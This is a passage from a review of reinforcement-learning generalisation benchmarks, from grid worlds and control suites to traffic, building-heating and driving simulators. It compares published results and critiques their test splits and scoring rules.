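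Results from 2026 show rapid progress on the easier game. Wizwand's *Environment Interaction on Craftax 1M environment interactions classic*, a list of published results, puts the best agent of May 2026 at 72.46% of the maximum return after a million steps, compared with 65% for a human expert. The human still leads 50.5 to 35.6 on a second measure that gives more weight to rare achievements. On the full game, the best return in Wizwand's *Reinforcement Learning on Craftax 1M environment interactions latest* is only 7.09% of the maximum. Both lists limit training to a million steps, so they measure how fast agents learn, and neither reports the gap between performance in training and test worlds.

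### Does the limited view make memory necessary?

An agent that sees only part of the grid may still solve a task without memory, for example by turning around until the goal comes into view. The evidence on whether tasks require memory differs between suites.

The clearest evidence that memory matters in MiniGrid comes from Tao and colleagues, who used two of its mazes in POBAX. Agents with memory did better than agents without it in both mazes. But these agents saw only a two-by-three patch, six squares instead of the usual 49, so the result doesn't show that memory matters as much with the standard view, especially in a single small room.

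Memory should help in BabyAI. Once an agent has turned towards a box "behind you", the box is no longer behind it, and an agent following a two-part instruction has to keep track of what it has done. However, every agent in the original experiments had a recurrent network, so the size of the benefit is unknown without a memoryless agent for comparison.

Jayawardana and colleagues give NetHack a full mark for unobserved context features, but this shows only that something varies out of the agent's sight. The agent also has less to remember because the game keeps the explored parts of a floor on the screen. In MiniHack, how much the agent must remember depends on the level, and a researcher can write one where the agent needs a clue from the start to make a choice at the end.

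XLand-MiniGrid is meant to require memory. It limits the number of steps so that an agent can't try everything again in each trial, and it adds misleading rules that create dead ends. An agent that forgets a dead end can walk into it 25 times. The argument is convincing, but the main experiments again lack a memoryless agent.

In Crafter, the agent is supposed to remember where the lakes are, but Tao and colleagues hid the inventory to make sure that memory would improve the score. In Craftax, PPO with a recurrent network entered the first dungeon considerably more often than PPO without one, and earned more reward. Both agents received the same observations, so some of the advantage could come from easier training rather than from remembered information. Neither made much progress beyond that dungeon, so we can't learn much from the experiment about how agents would handle the later floors.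 Agents have since improved, and Wizwand's *SOTA Achievement Success Rate benchmarks and papers with code* lists one that enters the dungeon in 96.5% of episodes.

### Are grid worlds too simple?

Craftax provides some support for the objection of Jayawardana and colleagues that grid worlds lack real-world complexity. In earlier experiments on simple grid mazes, agents generalised better when they trained only on levels where they had done much worse than possible. In Craftax, a more complicated grid world, this method was only slightly better than training on random worlds. Matthews and colleagues suggest that this is because random mazes are often useless for training, whereas Craftax nearly always generates good, solvable worlds. If a conclusion from a simple grid world can fail to hold in a more complicated one, it may also fail to hold in a real application.

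The same simplicity makes it easier to find out why an agent succeeds or fails. In one BabyAI experiment, an agent with no earlier practice needed 341,000 to 409,000 demonstrations to learn to find a named object in a maze. An agent that had first practised finding named objects in a single room needed 183,000 to 216,000, while one that had practised in mazes with just one object needed 444,000 to 602,000. The final task was the same each time, so the difference came from the earlier practice. With a real robot, wear and changing light could also have affected the result.

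Grid worlds are better suited to claims about learning and decision-making than about practical performance. MiniGrid can show that an agent copes with new layouts. BabyAI can show that it understands new combinations of familiar words, if the researcher holds those combinations out of training. NetHack supports claims about broad competence in a long and varied game, while researchers can use MiniHack to identify which change causes a failure. XLand-MiniGrid measures how well an agent discovers unfamiliar rules, and Crafter and Craftax mainly test exploration and long-term planning. A high score in any of them is weak evidence that an agent could control a warehouse cart, which has to deal with inertia, friction and imperfect sensors.

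| Suite | Control of contexts | Does memory matter? | In-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | Seed, grid size, rooms and objects | Yes with a tiny view, unclear with the usual one | Yes | Rough, such as more rooms |
| BabyAI | Seed, level and instruction | Probably, but not measured | Yes | Possible with held-out instructions |
| NetHack | Seed | Unclear | Yes | Not without extra work |
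| MiniHack | Any part of a level | Depends on the level | Yes | Yes, if the researcher designs one |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Rules, goals and room layout | Probably, but not measured | Yes | Yes, new types of goal |
| Crafter | Seed | Clearly, if the inventory is hidden | New worlds, but no separate test set | No |
| Craftax | Seed, or editing the world | Yes, in the first dungeon | Yes | No standard test |

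## How do control and robotics suites measure up?

Control suites include at least some of the inertia, friction and imperfect sensing that affect a warehouse cart and that grid worlds leave out. The agent moves a simulated body by choosing forces, motor torques or gripper movements, and a physics engine calculates the result. Mass and friction are parameters in the physics engine, so a researcher can change them as precisely as in the cart simulator. However, most of the bodies are simple, and few of the tasks are jobs that people need done.

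### CARL

CARL's pendulum exercise shows how the library turns physical constants into context features. The agent applies a torque u to swing a rod upright and keep it there. If θ is the rod's angle from upright and v its angular speed, each time step Δt changes them as follows:

v ← v + [(3g/2l) sin θ + 3u/(ml²)] Δt

θ ← θ + vΔt

In the standard pendulum task, gravity and the rod's length and mass never change. CARL lets researchers choose new values for each episode. Doubling the length halves gravity's effect on the rod's angular acceleration but cuts the effect of a given torque to a quarter, so a policy trained on the standard rod will push too weakly.

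Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent on the standard pendulum and then varied one setting at a time, from 0.1 to 2.2 times its usual value. Changing the range of starting angles and speeds made little difference, but performance was brittle when gravity, length, the time step or the maximum speed changed. Some of these variations may be too hard for any agent, so a low score doesn't necessarily show a failure to generalise.

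A second experiment addresses this problem by comparing a general agent with specialists. The general agent learned to balance poles of 64 different lengths on a cart without being told the length, while a separate specialist trained on each length. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average than the specialists and completed about 40% fewer episodes. Most of the lengths were therefore manageable one at a time, and the difficulty came from handling them all with one policy.

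CARL also makes it easy to test beyond the training range. In *CARL*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2021) trained agents to land a spacecraft in gravity drawn from a normal distribution centred on that of Mars. The Moon fell within the distribution, while Pluto, Earth, Neptune and Jupiter fell outside it. The direction of a change can matter as much as its size, since among the planets outside the distribution, agents failed least often on Pluto, where the weak gravity gave them more time to land.

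Jayawardana and colleagues give CARL no mark for unobserved context features, although, according to CARL's 2021 paper, users can "switch to a hidden context version". Even if the mark covers only the kind of random variation a seed produces, CARL should get it, because its spacecraft task generates a new landscape for every episode.

They also give CARL no mark for realism. That is fair for its pole and pendulum tasks, but harsh for its task of designing RNA molecules that fold into given structures.

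### Does it help to see the context?

Seeing the context can't lower the best return an agent can achieve, because the agent could always ignore it. But the agent has to learn to use the context, and experiments on CARL show that it often fails to do so.

When Benjamins and colleagues varied the viscosity around a two-legged walker, agents given the viscosity learned faster and reached higher scores. When they varied a pendulum's length, agents given the length scored about the same on average as those without it, but did better in some new contexts and far worse in others. When they varied gravity and pole length together, the agent without context information did much better. The researchers suspect that the two effects cancelled out, so a single policy could handle the variation.

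Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found even larger differences. They compared agents that couldn't see the context, agents that received it as an extra input and agents that learned to infer it from recent experience. The figures below are areas under the training curve, averaged over ten runs, and higher is better:

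| Task | What varies | Hidden | Shown | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Time step | 287,170 | 283,847 | 285,528 |
| Pendulum | Length | −115,649 | −80,745 | −78,892 |
| Mountain Car | Engine power | 1,722 | 1,104,599 | 510,677 |
| Four-legged Ant | Body mass | 57,552 | −20,673 | 62,282 |

In Mountain Car, the power could be negative, which reverses the controls. An agent that knows neither the power nor what its earlier pushes did can't tell which way to push. In Ant, however, showing agents the mass ruined training, and they also did much worse in the tests. The reason is unclear, but the mass was a raw number between 25 and 75 in training, and such a large input may have disrupted the network.

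These figures cover training only, and the ranking could reverse in testing. Ndir and colleagues also tried an older way of inferring the context, which scored only 103,512 in Mountain Car training. But it beat their own method on new values of engine power, both within the training range (0.58 against 0.32) and outside it (0.55 against −0.12). On this test scale, random play scores 0 and an agent trained only on the standard setting scores 1.

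Agents with memory give a better idea of what a hidden context costs, because they can work some of it out. Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, used Dreamer, a method that learns a world model with memory and practises inside it. They varied gravity together with pole length in one task, and gravity together with motor strength in another. These are the scores in extrapolation tests, where 0 is random play and 1 is a specialist:

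| Task and input | Trained on one context | Hidden | Shown as an extra input | Built into the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, numbers | 0.945 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.997 |
| Pole, images | 0.038 | 0.149 | 0.257 | 0.334 |
| Walker, numbers | 0.520 | 0.764 | 0.727 | 0.677 |
| Walker, images | 0.503 | 0.666 | 0.724 | 0.691 |

Observing the context more than doubled the score in the second row when the world model used the context throughout, but lowered the score in the third row. All the agents trained on varied contexts scored at least 0.95 inside the training range, so an in-distribution test would have shown little difference between them.

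CARL can support a good test of partial observability, but a researcher has to check each hidden feature, for instance by measuring predictive headroom.

### Changing only the appearance

The DeepMind Control Suite, or DM Control, is a standard collection of simulated bodies that agents can control from camera images. The camera view, lighting and background are normally constant. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds random colours, camera positions and video backgrounds, each with an adjustable strength, without changing the physics. The distractions can stay fixed or change during an episode.

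In the first experiment, agents trained on the ordinary images and were tested with one distraction at a time. The best methods lost half their score when the distraction's strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.6 for colours and 0.2 for the camera. For backgrounds, they lost half when the video made up less than a tenth of the blended picture. In another experiment, agents trained with video backgrounds and were tested on 30 new ones. Adding training videos improved the test results, but only up to a point.

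Stone and colleagues then combined all three distractions. These are the average scores for two learning methods, both of which randomly crop the training images:

| Method | No distractions | Easy, still | Easy, moving | Medium, still | Medium, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with cropping | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| QT-Opt with cropping | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |

The methods scored almost equally on ordinary images but not on distracting ones. The three distractions also lowered scores more in combination than their separate effects would suggest. In the easy setting with movement, a variant of QT-Opt kept 84%, 93% and 83% of its score with each distraction alone. If the effects were independent, it would have kept about 65% with all three, but it kept only 33%.

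In the combined test, agents faced the same kinds of distraction in training and testing, including the same small set of videos. Its scores therefore measure how well agents learn amid distractions, while the earlier experiments are better evidence of transfer. The DMControl Generalization Benchmark (DMC-GB) separates training and test conditions more clearly by training agents on ordinary scenes and testing them with random colours or video backgrounds.

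As in KAGE-Bench, any drop in score must come from the agent's response to the new images. A new camera angle is a partial exception, because it can also hide a leg behind the body. To check how well agents could do without useful images, Stone and colleagues turned the camera backwards so that it showed nothing relevant. In the medium setting with movement, the methods did only slightly better than agents given this backwards view.

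None of these tests can show whether an agent copes with a heavier body or a slippery floor, because a policy that ignores every distraction could still fall over when the friction changes.

### The Real-World RL suite

The Real-World RL suite, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues used in their experiments, also builds on DM Control, but it changes how the bodies behave instead of how they look. Researchers can add delays, sensor faults and altered physical properties separately or together, and can let a property such as pole length drift from one episode to the next.

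A delay makes a task partially observable even if every sensor is accurate. If pushes on the cart take effect three steps late, its next movements depend on three pushes that the agent has already chosen, and the cart's current position and speed don't reveal them. An agent that remembers those pushes can allow for them.

The suite is also suited to a different kind of score. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, a survey, explain that research on robustness usually looks for the policy with the best worst-case return:

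max over policies π of [min over conditions c in a set C of J(π, c)]

In the earlier example, whether policy A or policy B had the higher average return depended on the share of easy contexts. B always has the higher worst-case return, because it scores 60 in hard contexts and A scores 30. With this measure, the designer doesn't need to know how often each context occurs, but still has to decide which extremes to include in the set.

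The suite has no standard division into training and test contexts, but a researcher could train on some friction values and test on others.

### Meta-World and its two reward systems

Robot-arm suites look more practical. Meta-World has 50 tasks for one simulated arm, such as closing a door or picking up an object and moving it. Jayawardana and colleagues give it a partial mark for realism but object that robotics suites often tightly restrict their context features. In Meta-World, the standard contexts within a task vary only the positions of the goal and the objects, so an agent that can open a drawer in different positions might still fail if the drawer is stiff.

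The standard protocols, described in *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), don't measure zero-shot transfer either. In MT10 and MT50, an agent trains on 10 or 50 tasks and is scored on the same ones. In ML10 and ML45, it trains on 10 or 45 tasks and is tested on five new ones, but McLean and colleagues gave it ten practice episodes before scoring it.

The protocol also determines whether the agent can see the goal. In Meta-World's MT versions, the agent receives the goal's coordinates. In the ML versions, zeros replace the coordinates, and the agent has to work out the goal from experience. Results on Meta-World can therefore come from tasks with visible or hidden goals.

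McLean and colleagues found a more basic problem, which is that researchers had been comparing results from different versions of the benchmark. The developers had replaced the original rewards (V1) with new ones (V2) without documenting the change properly. In the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward rises to about 1,200 per step, while V2 rewards range from 0 to 10 in every task. McLean and colleagues ran three learning methods on MT10 with both sets of rewards. These are the success rates in per cent, next to the published ones:

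| Method | Published | V1 rewards | V2 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

When both methods were trained with the same rewards, SM scored slightly higher than MOORE with the V2 rewards and ten percentage points higher with V1. The published figures put MOORE 17 percentage points ahead, but MOORE's figure came from V2, while SM's matches the V1 result.

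The mistake was easy to miss because the two versions used different rewards to train agents but the same definition of success to score them. The rewards affected how well the agents learned. The methods use one network to estimate future reward in every task, which seems to be easier when the rewards have similar scales.

Some researchers had noticed the new rewards earlier. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) attributed its unexpected baseline results to them and pointed to the public discussion that had led to the change. Others kept copying old figures into new comparisons. The 2025 release lets researchers choose between the old and new rewards. It also lets them assemble their own sets of tasks, which makes more controlled tests possible. McLean and colleagues advise researchers to run the competing methods themselves.

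### RLBench and CausalWorld

RLBench is another collection of robot-arm tasks that resemble everyday chores. Jayawardana and colleagues give it full marks for observed and unobserved features and for both kinds of testing, but only a partial mark for realism. Their criticism of narrow context ranges also applies to RLBench, so its held-out contexts may differ very little from the training ones.

In CausalWorld, a three-fingered robot pushes, lifts and stacks blocks. These tasks are less like useful jobs than many in RLBench, but CausalWorld is better for finding out which change an agent can't handle. Researchers can set the blocks' masses, sizes and colours, the friction of the floor and the shape to build, changing one at a time or several together. Each has separate ranges for training and testing.

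### SPARC: racing unfamiliar cars

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on held-out dynamics in Gran Turismo 7, a detailed racing simulator. The paper ranks about 500 cars by how unusual their features are, including mass, length and type of drive. The agents trained on the most typical 80% and then drove the other 100 or so without further training.

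The SPARC method trains two policies at the same time. The first receives the car's features, which an encoder condenses into a short list of numbers, z. The second receives only recent observations and actions, from which it produces an estimate ẑ, and it learns by minimising (z − ẑ)². Only the second policy drives in the test, so it has to infer what kind of car it is driving. An older method, RMA, trains the two policies one after the other.

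The table shows results for the unfamiliar cars, averaged over three training runs. The first number is the lap time divided by that of the game's built-in driver, so lower is better, and a car that failed to finish counts as 2. The percentage of cars that finished is in brackets:

| Agent | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context or history | 1.064 (95.2%) | 1.175 (81.9%) | 0.956 (100%) |
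| History only | 1.083 (92.6%) | 1.120 (86.7%) | 0.955 (99.3%) |
| RMA | 1.056 (97.1%) | 1.300 (78.0%) | 0.967 (100%) |
| SPARC | 1.049 (98.1%) | 1.120 (89.0%) | 0.963 (100%) |
| Context shown | 1.135 (90.9%) | 1.118 (89.6%) | 1.135 (85.3%) |

The agent that saw the car's features was the fastest on all three tracks with familiar cars, but the worst on two of them with unfamiliar cars. The first agent in the table, which is a fair comparison because it also has no memory, did better on both of those tracks. Perhaps the agent that saw the features had learned responses to familiar values that didn't suit new ones.

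SPARC's advantage on Grand Valley depends on the penalty for not finishing. Excluding failures, SPARC's average ratio is about 1.03, and the agent without context or history averages about 1.02. SPARC finished with more cars, probably including difficult ones, but its completed laps were not faster on average. If a failure had counted as 1.4 instead of 2, the simpler agent would have been slightly ahead. On the Nürburgring, SPARC and the agent with history were practically tied on lap time.

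A more controlled test used one car and varied its engine power and mass. The agents trained on values between 75% and 125% of normal and were tested on values from 50% to 150%. Outside the training range, SPARC finished 99.9% of the time and RMA 99.2%. RMA failed mainly when the car was light and its engine powerful, a combination that separate tests of power and mass could have missed.

Grooten and colleagues also tested the agents after an update had changed the game's physics. This test is particularly convincing because the game's developers, not the researchers, chose the change. The share of unfamiliar cars with which an agent failed to finish was under 5% for SPARC and about 10% for the agent that saw the car's features, which didn't describe the new physics.

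The last experiments used three simulated walkers and runners in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, with test winds that covered twice the training range. The average returns outside the training range were mixed:

| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context or history | 5,725 | 1,274 | 2,496 |
| History only | 8,760 | 1,367 | 1,535 |
| RMA | 9,034 | 1,308 | 2,306 |
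| SPARC | 10,018 | 1,348 | 2,528 |
| Context shown | 7,821 | 1,710 | 2,325 |

Knowing the wind clearly helped in Hopper. In Walker2d, SPARC's lead over the agent with neither context nor history was well within the margin of error, and the agent with history alone did much worse. Other groups can repeat these tests more easily than the racing tests because Gran Turismo is a commercial game.

| Suite | Basis in a real task | Control of contexts | Does missing information matter? | In-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
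|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARL | Weak, except RNA design | Precise, mostly physical | Depends on the task and agent | Yes | Yes |
| DM Control variants | Weak | Appearance only | Little, unless the camera hides something | Yes, in the Distracting Control Suite | Appearance only |
| Real-World RL suite | Real difficulties, artificial tasks | Physics, delays and noise | Probably, with delays | Yes | Possible, but no standard split |
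| Meta-World | Partial | Tasks and positions | Yes, if the goal is hidden | Yes | New tasks, after practice |
| RLBench | Partial | Adjustable, but often narrow | Not measured | Yes | Yes |
| CausalWorld | Weak | Precise, including physics and goals | Not measured | Yes | Yes |
| SPARC's tests | Detailed cars, but a game | Car model, power, mass and wind | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |

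## Do benchmarks built on real applications do better?

Several benchmarks simulate practical tasks, such as driving, heating buildings and running a dam, with real maps, weather records or recorded traffic. Their contexts are usually more realistic than those of games and simple control tasks. But some of the main published results on these benchmarks come from contexts the agent trained on, which are a poor test of generalisation even when they are realistic.

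### How IntersectionZoo gets a million scenarios

In IntersectionZoo's eco-driving task, the learned policy controls only some of the cars, and simulated people drive the rest. The policy also affects the human-driven cars, because a car that slows down early makes those behind it slow down too. The aim is to minimise

J = Σ (Eᵢ + λTᵢ), with the sum over all vehicles i

where Eᵢ is a vehicle's total emissions, Tᵢ is its travel time and λ sets how much time matters. During training, the reward favours speed and penalises both emissions and stopping. Jayawardana and colleagues added the penalty for stopping because the controlled cars could otherwise cut emissions by parking at the start of the road and blocking everyone behind them.

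They assembled the scenarios from these sources:

| Part of the scenario | Source |
|---|---|
| Lanes, turn lanes and speed limits | OpenStreetMap |
| Slopes | US geological surveys |
| Traffic volume | Official daily averages, converted to peak and off-peak rates |
| Types, ages and fuels of vehicles | Databases for MOVES, a standard US emissions model |
| Temperature and humidity | US weather records |
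| Timing of the traffic lights | A computer search for the best fixed plan |
| Human driving | A formula fitted to drone recordings of traffic |
| Emissions | Neural networks that imitate MOVES |

The roads, traffic volumes and weather come from records, but the light timings, driver behaviour and emissions are modelled. Real traffic lights may follow worse plans than the ones the search found. The driving formula is based on ordinary traffic, and people may react differently to a car that slows down for no obvious reason. A policy could also learn to exploit errors in the networks that predict emissions, much as the robots in Habitat exploited sliding along walls.

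The number of scenarios comes from multiplying the intersections by four seasons, five shares of controlled cars, two times of day and two engine types:

16,334 × 4 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 1,306,720

The paper mentions four shares of controlled cars but lists five. With four, the total would be 1,045,376, which is still over a million.

Each intersection appears in 80 of these scenarios with the same lanes, slopes and speed limits. If a researcher held out a random tenth of the scenarios, nearly every test intersection would also appear in training with different weather or engines. To test on new intersections, a researcher has to hold out all 80 scenarios for each one. The cities range from 282 intersections in Salt Lake City to 4,276 in Los Angeles.

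### What the cars can see

Each controlled car receives its own speed, lane, planned turn and distance to the light. It is given the light's colour, how long the colour will last and when the light will turn green in later cycles. It also receives the speed, distance and turn signals of the nearest cars ahead and behind, in its own lane and the lanes on either side.

The car also observes part of the context, including the temperature, its fuel type, the share of controlled cars, the speed limit, and the number and length of the lanes. It doesn't observe the slope of the road or any measure of how aggressively other people drive.

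Some of the missing information probably matters. For example, a car that can't see the whole queue at a light may arrive too early and have to stop. But the published experiments don't compare agents with more and less information, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### The results in Atlanta and Salt Lake City

Jayawardana and colleagues compare learned policies with two simpler ways of driving, the formula for human driving and GLOSA. GLOSA is a commercial method that slows a car early so that it glides towards a red light instead of idling there.

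They score emissions separately for each approach (a road leading into an intersection). If a policy raises emissions or lets fewer vehicles through than human drivers would, they replace its result on that approach with the human one. The score is the percentage reduction in total emissions after these replacements.

They tested five learning methods in summer conditions, with a third of the cars under the policy's control. PPO and DDPG are general-purpose methods. In MAPPO and MADDPG, the network that estimates future reward receives information about all the cars during training, and GCRL uses a network designed to help the cars coordinate:

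| Method | Atlanta | Salt Lake City |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 4.47% | 0.0% |
| DDPG | 2.84% | 2.95% |
| GLOSA | 2.30% | 0.95% |
| MAPPO | 1.11% | 0.61% |
| PPO | 0.47% | 0.05% |
| GCRL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Only DDPG beat GLOSA in both cities. MADDPG was the best method in Atlanta but had no measurable benefit in Salt Lake City. Eco-driving studies normally report reductions of a few per cent, which could still save a lot of carbon dioxide across a country.

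The paper describes these results as in-distribution generalisation, but each policy was evaluated on the same city it was trained on, and the paper reports no held-out intersections. The table therefore shows how well one policy can handle hundreds of intersections it has trained on. Each run had 5,000 episodes, or about eight per intersection in Atlanta and 18 in Salt Lake City if they were spread evenly. With so few episodes, a policy has little opportunity to memorise each intersection, but only a test on other intersections could show whether it generalises.

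The scores are also probably optimistic, because Jayawardana and colleagues trained each method four times and reported the policy that did best in the evaluation. If the scores of repeated runs follow a normal distribution, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean. They chose the best policy by reward and traffic flow as well as emissions, so the effect on the emissions score may be smaller. They don't report how much the four runs differed.

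The rule about harmful results can make a bad policy look good. Here is an invented example with two approaches and no change in traffic flow:

| Approach | Human drivers | Learned policy | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | 130 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 210 | 180 |

The policy raises total emissions by 5%, but it is scored as a 10% reduction. This scoring rule makes sense if a city can switch the policy off wherever it does harm, but the city would have to know in advance where that is. A fairer test would use one set of simulations to decide where to use the policy and another to score it.

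Under this rule, no policy can score below zero. Even a policy that changed emissions at random would get a positive score, because only its lucky results would count. PPO's 0.05% in Salt Lake City is therefore very weak evidence that it learned anything useful. GCRL's 0.0% could come from a policy that drives just like a person or from one that makes every approach worse.

### New combinations and a new city

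In two further experiments, Jayawardana and colleagues did test policies on new contexts. For the first, they generated artificial intersections and kept one region of the possible settings out of training:

| Feature | Full range | Held-out region |
|---|---|---|
| Lanes and signal phases | Six combinations | Two of the six |
| Vehicles per hour | 100–600 | 400–500 |
| Green phase (seconds) | 20–32 | 26–29 |
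| Red phase (seconds) | 20–32 | 26–29 |
| Lane length (metres) | 100–775 | 325–500 |
| Speed limit (metres per second) | 16–20 | 17–18 |
| Signal offset (seconds) | 1–3 | 2–3 |

Every value in the held-out region also occurs in training, so this tests combinatorial interpolation. PPO and DDPG both failed the test, doing worse than human drivers in most cases.

The test seems easier than its name suggests. If the features vary independently and evenly, the held-out region makes up

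1/3 × 1/5 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 7/27 × 1/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.000135

of the full range, or about one part in 7,400. A training intersection needs only one value outside the region, so it could match a test intersection in everything except a speed limit of 18.1 instead of 18. The policies may have failed because they never learned to handle the generated intersections in general, rather than because the combinations were new. A score on the training intersections would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't give one. Jayawardana and colleagues say that they mainly wanted to demonstrate what the benchmark can do.

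In the second experiment, policies trained in Salt Lake City were tested in Atlanta, where both PPO and DDPG did poorly. The paper describes this as a test of productivity, or extrapolation. But two cities can have the same kinds of intersections in different proportions, and an Atlanta intersection may be similar enough to one in Salt Lake City to require no extrapolation. Researchers could test extrapolation by separately scoring the Atlanta intersections whose features fall outside Salt Lake City's range.

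### Building2Building and the 100 unseen houses

The contexts in Building2Building are 6,000 simulated buildings, with 1,000 each of houses, restaurants, warehouses, shops, small offices and medium-sized offices. They run in EnergyPlus, an established simulator of heat and energy use. Taboga and colleagues based the houses on statistics on Québec homes. They generated the other buildings from standard designs for 16 places in North America, varying features such as size, insulation and windows within limits that suit the local climate. These buildings are therefore plausible, but nobody has checked that each kind is as common in the benchmark as in real cities.

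The agent controls equipment such as fans and air dampers. At each step its reward is

r = −(average squared temperature error) − w × (energy use / usual energy use)

where "usual" refers to a conventional controller in the same type of building and climate, and w sets how much energy matters. The final score is the agent's return divided by the return of a conventional controller. Since both returns are negative, lower scores are better. For example, an agent with a return of −50 scores 0.5 if the conventional controller's return is −100.

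In the main experiment, which changed only the building's dynamics, agents had to keep houses at a constant temperature in winter, with no penalty for using energy. Taboga and colleagues compared three kinds of agent on 100 houses from the test set:

- Each specialist trained only on the house in which it was tested.
- The general agent trained on a variety of other houses.
- The informed agent trained in the same way but also received facts about each house, such as its floor area and year of construction.

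The specialists did best by a wide margin, followed by the informed agent and then the general one. All three usually kept the temperature close to the target, but the general and informed agents did much worse in a few houses. A median over 100 houses doesn't show these failures, so the full distribution of temperature errors is more useful to anyone deciding whether to install the controller.

The informed agent's advantage shows that the hidden facts matter. Neither agent had memory, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent could work out the same information from how the house responds to heating.

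The specialists did better partly because each trained for longer in its own house. Every agent trained for four million steps, and an episode covers one 90-day winter, or 25,920 steps, so a specialist trained for about 154 winters in the same house. The general agent used 16 simulations at a time and switched houses after every episode, so it could have trained in at most 160 of the 900 training houses, usually for a single winter each. Longer training alone might narrow the gap.

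A specialist isn't always a good upper limit, either. In another set of experiments, Taboga and colleagues trained separate agents on eight buildings of each type. With a constant target and no energy penalty, the median score for houses was 0.09 in one season, far better than the conventional controller, and 3.23 in the other, much worse. In shops, the agents beat the conventional controller in only 2 of 64 comparisons. That controller had an advantage because the researchers had tuned its settings on the test buildings.

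The last experiment used a single policy for shops, restaurants, small offices and medium-sized offices, although these buildings have different sensors and controls. The policy represents a building as a set of parts, such as rooms and heating units. It converts the readings from each part into a common format, combines them with a transformer network and converts the results into commands for each part. After a million training steps, the policy beat the conventional controller in some of the 20 unseen buildings.

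This shows that a policy can handle new buildings with different controls. The benchmark's protocol for building types holds out a whole type of building, but this experiment doesn't appear to. If an agent trained on shops then performed well in a warehouse, that would be stronger evidence of transfer between types.

### Gym4ReaL: new years in the same place

Gym4ReaL covers six applications, and most of its tests use new conditions in the same system. Salaorni and colleagues also list the difficulties in each task. "Outside influences" below means that something relevant changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the rainfall or a market price:

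| Task | Difficulties listed | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing water from a dam | Outside influences | 13 later years |
| Operating a lift | Outside influences | Random arrivals of passengers |
| Managing a home battery | Outside influences | A later year and 28 new households |
| Picking up metal hinges with a robot arm | Camera images | Positions of the objects |
| Trading euros and dollars | Outside influences, missing information, changing conditions | A separate year |
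| Supplying a town with water | Outside influences | 1,000 new demand patterns |

The dam task uses records from Lake Como in Italy between 1946 and 2010. A year's inflow and demand can count as a context, because they are fixed beforehand and affect how the water level responds to the agent's actions. The agent trains on 52 years and is tested on the 13 that follow. PPO beat all the simple rules in this test, including one that released water according to recent demand.

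This is a realistic way to test a controller for Lake Como, since an operator would also train it on past data and use it in the future. But it doesn't test whether the controller would work on other lakes, where the reservoir's size or the outlet's shape could differ. Researchers can enter the details of another lake, though Salaorni and colleagues warn that this takes specialist knowledge and that long records may be hard to find.

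In the list of difficulties, only the trading task counts as partially observable, but the dam and battery agents also lack useful information. The dam agent receives the water level, the average recent demand and the date, but not the inflow. An agent with memory could estimate yesterday's inflow from changes in the water level, which would help to predict today's inflow when heavy rain lasts for several days. The battery agent has to use the previous hour's demand and solar power as estimates of the current values.

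Gym4ReaL is therefore realistic and tests agents in new contexts, but the range of contexts is narrow. The published comparisons also focus on test scores and leave out the training scores needed to calculate a generalisation gap.

### Driving through recorded traffic

MetaDrive provides both artificial and recorded roads, so researchers can test whether training on one helps with the other. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) explain in *MetaDrive* that the road generator joins random pieces, such as curves, junctions and roundabouts. If a new piece overlaps the existing road, the generator tries another, and after too many failures it removes the last piece and continues from there. Researchers can set features such as the number of lanes, the amount of traffic and the grip of the tyres.

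On generated roads, agents trained on a single map did much worse on new ones. Adding more training maps raised the test success rate until it matched the success rate on the training maps.

Li and colleagues then used recordings from Waymo, a company that operates driverless cars, with 1,000 scenes for training and 100 different ones for testing. More training scenes again improved the test results. With over 100 training scenes, agents did slightly better in the test than in training. Li and colleagues suspect this is because they carefully picked the test scenes by hand, while some of the training scenes were faulty. If so, the difference reflects the quality of the data rather than unusually good generalisation.

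Training on generated maps didn't transfer so well to recorded scenes. When Li and colleagues tested agents trained on generated maps in the recorded scenes, adding more generated maps to the training did not improve performance. In another experiment, they kept the number of training scenes at 100 and replaced some of the generated scenes with recorded ones. Agents trained on more recorded scenes did better in the recorded test. A wide variety of training contexts is therefore not enough if they don't vary in the same ways as the contexts the agent will encounter in use.

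*Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022) relies entirely on recorded traffic. It takes 134,453 nine-second scenes from Waymo's data and replaces some of the human drivers with agents. Each agent has eight seconds to reach the place where the human driver it replaced ended up, at about the same speed and facing the same way. It sees only what lies within 80 metres and a 120-degree field of view, though it can turn its head to see more, and other vehicles can block its line of sight.

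Vinitsky and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of scenes and tested them on 200 other scenes. Performance fell as the training set grew to 1,000 scenes, because the agents struggled with the variety. The gap between training and test results shrank as the training set grew, and disappeared at 10,000 scenes. Agents trained on 10,000 scenes got their vehicles to their goals 71.7% of the time in the test, and the vehicles collided 20.3% of the time. The gap might return with better agents that score closer to perfect in training.

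The failures were most common where vehicles had to wait for each other or merge. To measure how much vehicles needed to coordinate, Vinitsky and colleagues counted how often each driver's recorded path crossed another's. About three-quarters of the vehicles had no crossings, and success fell sharply as the number of crossings rose. The overall average therefore mostly describes vehicles that had little need to coordinate.

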